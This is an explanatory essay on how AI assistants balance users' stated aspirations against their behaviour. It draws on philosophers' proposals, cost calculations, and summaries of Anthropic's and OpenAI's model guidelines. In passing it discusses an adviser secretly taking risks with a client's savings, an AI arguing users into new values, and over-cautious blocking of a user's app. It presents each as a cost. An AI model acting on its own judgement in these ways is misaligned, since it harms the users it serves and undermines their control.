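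Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they would like to be. It gives the advice that seems most likely to bring the two closer. The second model is especially hard to get right because people's ideas of who they want to be can be vague, romanticised or contradictory. People may also lose interest in a goal as they learn more about it.

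Suppose a man says in January that he wants to read novels instead of using social media. In March he says that he is happy with social media after all, because he has found a gardening group there. An adviser that always followed his original goal would keep recommending novels, while one that always followed his latest statement would drop the goal at once, even if he had announced the change at midnight after three hours of scrolling.

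Lang's solution is "co-reasoning". The adviser discusses with the user whether the user has really reconsidered or is just giving in to temptation, and points out conflicts between what he says, what he aspires to and what he does. The adviser takes changes in the user's aspirations into account, but accepts a radical change only with an equally radical justification, such as an experience that transformed the user's outlook.

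This condition would be excessive for everyday choices, such as joining a gardening group, but it makes more sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as cashing in a pension. Lang thinks a co-reasoning adviser would also have to be able to discuss every area of philosophy competently. An adviser that good at arguing might talk its user into new values. Lang hopes the user's active part in the discussion will prevent this, but people who tend to trust an AI that agrees with them may not argue back.

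### Stand-ins and tools

How closely an assistant should copy its user also depends on its job. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare AI agents with people who act for others. Lawyers and personal assistants represent their clients and have a duty to portray them faithfully. Doctors and travel agents don't represent anyone in this sense, and people go to them mainly for good results.

An assistant that answers emails in the man's name is acting as a stand-in. It would misrepresent him if it were much bolder or more cautious than he is, and his past emails are good evidence of how he would reply. But when an assistant limits his screen time, he is using it as a tool, and it would fail at that job if it imitated his habit of opening the app every hour. The same assistant may do both jobs, so it makes more sense to decide for each task whether it is a stand-in or a tool than to decide once for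 the whole assistant.

The developer of a tool decides how it behaves, but users keep some control by choosing between versions whose track records they can compare. One compromise is to follow the user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. A self-driving car, for instance, shouldn't learn to exceed the speed limit by 30 miles per hour because its owner does.

The choice between the two models depends partly on whether people care how the assistant gets its results. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only because she wanted more money in the end, she has lost nothing. But if she dislikes having risks taken with her savings, the bet has harmed her even though it made her richer.

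The same applies to a traveller whose assistant books a tight connection that she just manages to catch. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether she hates rushing or cares only about catching the flight. Her past arrival times may be the same either way, so the assistant should ask before taking more risk than she would.

### A missed flight or an hour's wait

If an assistant can't tell which source is right, it can compare the costs of being wrong. Suppose the traveller says she needs an extra hour to get through the airport, but her logs suggest that she doesn't. The hour is worth $40 to her. If she does need it, leaving later will give her a 30% chance of missing a flight, which would cost her $500. That is an average cost of $150. If $p$ is the probability that she needs the hour, leaving early is cheaper on average when

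$$150p > 40$$

This is true whenever $p$ is above about 27%. The assistant can therefore have good reason to do as she says even if it thinks she is probably wrong. But if she could easily get a later flight and missing the first would cost her only $100, leaving later would cost at most $30 on average. She should then leave later even if she is right about needing the hour, unless she is cautious enough to pay extra for certainty.

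The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when people make a decision for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, the driver of a carpool discovers that the seatbelts in the back are broken. The driver would need the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to fix the seatbelts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go without.

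Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule considers the losses people may suffer but not the gains they may miss. A client whose financial adviser is too cautious has grounds to complain about losing the chance to make more money. Giving losses more weight than missed gains is a form of caution, so the case for the rule is partly circular. Too much caution can also be expensive for a traveller. If she flies once a month and spends an unnecessary hour at the airport each time, she loses 12 hours a year, worth $480 to her, which is almost as much as a missed flight would cost.

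It also matters how soon anyone will notice a mistake. If the assistant wrongly blocks the man's social media app, he will probably complain within the hour, but if it wrongly gives up on helping him, he may never mention it. An assistant that waits for complaints will therefore learn that it was wrong to block the app much more often than it will learn that it was wrong to give up.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

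In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks them to weigh a user's request against the user's deeper goals, autonomy and wellbeing. They should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should still try to fix it that way.

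A user's wellbeing includes their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because Claude adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Claude can avoid imposing its own idea of a good life by drawing on common human judgements, for example that flattery is corrosive and moralising is disrespectful.

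This guidance suggests that Claude should help the man cut down without lecturing him. It is less clear what Claude should do if he says "just show me the feed". Claude could respect his autonomy by showing it and still remind him of his goal first, out of concern for his wellbeing, but it would have to judge how much to say.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on a ranking of instructions. In the version of 27 October 2025, rules that nobody can override rank highest, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then developers, then users. Default guidelines rank lowest, and a model can set them aside because of the context or the user's history, even if nobody has told it to. A later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one of the same rank, but when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming the earlier context still matters.

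By these rules, the man's hourly visits wouldn't cancel his request, because they aren't an instruction. "Show me the feed" is an instruction, so the model should follow it, though it could reasonably assume that he wants help again tomorrow. OpenAI also tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. It wants to prevent misunderstandings such as a model deleting all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop".

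OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If the models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

OpenAI sets some limits to protect users' wellbeing. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section that nobody can override, to discourage behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The main changes the notes describe for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates instead concern teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do.

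For this man, the two companies' approaches would probably lead to similar behaviour. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement, which it says can adapt better to new situations but is less predictable than rules. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

### Checking with the user

An assistant can often learn more about a conflict by showing it to the user, as Lang recommends. It might tell the man that he opened the app 16 times yesterday, for a total of 70 minutes, and ask whether he still wants help. If he is surprised, he had probably underestimated his use. If he says he was answering his sister, the assistant had misread the visits. If he says he knows and is annoyed with himself, he probably does want to change. If he says he no longer minds, the assistant can drop the goal.

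His answer may still be wrong. The figures might embarrass him into promising to do better, or he might make up a plausible reason for visits he made without thinking. The log may also be inaccurate. The assistant should therefore describe his behaviour neutrally and give him an easy way to say that he has changed his mind.

A reversible trial tests whether he likes the change in practice. The assistant could offer to turn off the app's notifications for two weeks and let him turn them back on at any time. If he uses the app less and is glad of it, his request was probably serious. If he turns the notifications back on the first evening, he may not have meant it, but he may also have missed an important message or found the first day unusually hard. If he leaves them off, that could be inertia, so at the end the assistant should ask him to choose again, with neither option preselected.

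Trials are a poor way to learn about rare disasters. If the traveller tried a later train for her next three flights, she would learn what an extra half hour at home is like, but very little about the risk of missing a flight, because she would probably catch all three anyway.

The assistant can also ask again after a delay. Suppose that 90% of people who seriously want to cut down would say so again two weeks later, compared with 60% of those who didn't really mean it. If the assistant starts with even odds, hearing the same answer again should make it only 60% sure that the man is serious:

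$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.60} = 0.60$$

If he gives a different answer, the probability that he is serious about cutting down should fall to 20%, because only 10% of serious people would change their answer, compared with 40% of the others. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence than a repeated one, which may just be what he thinks he ought to say. If he wants to cut down every morning but not in the evening, the assistant has learned when his preference changes, but not which preference should count. It could then ask him, at a calm moment, which of the two he wants it to follow.

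Varying the default can show how much of his behaviour depends on convenience. On randomly chosen days, the assistant could move the app from his home screen into a folder, so that opening it takes one more tap. If he opens it 16 times on ordinary days and 15 times on folder days, convenience has little effect, though the cause could be either a strong habit or a real wish to read. If the number falls to six, the extra tap was enough to prevent ten visits, which suggests that he didn't care much about them.

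That conclusion would be wrong if he couldn't find the app, or if he read the same posts on his laptop instead. The assistant should look at his total use across devices and ask whether he missed anything. It should also get his permission before it starts. OpenAI's 2025 principles for agents, summarised in the release notes, allow an assistant to act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and a request for help with reading less doesn't obviously include permission to experiment on him.
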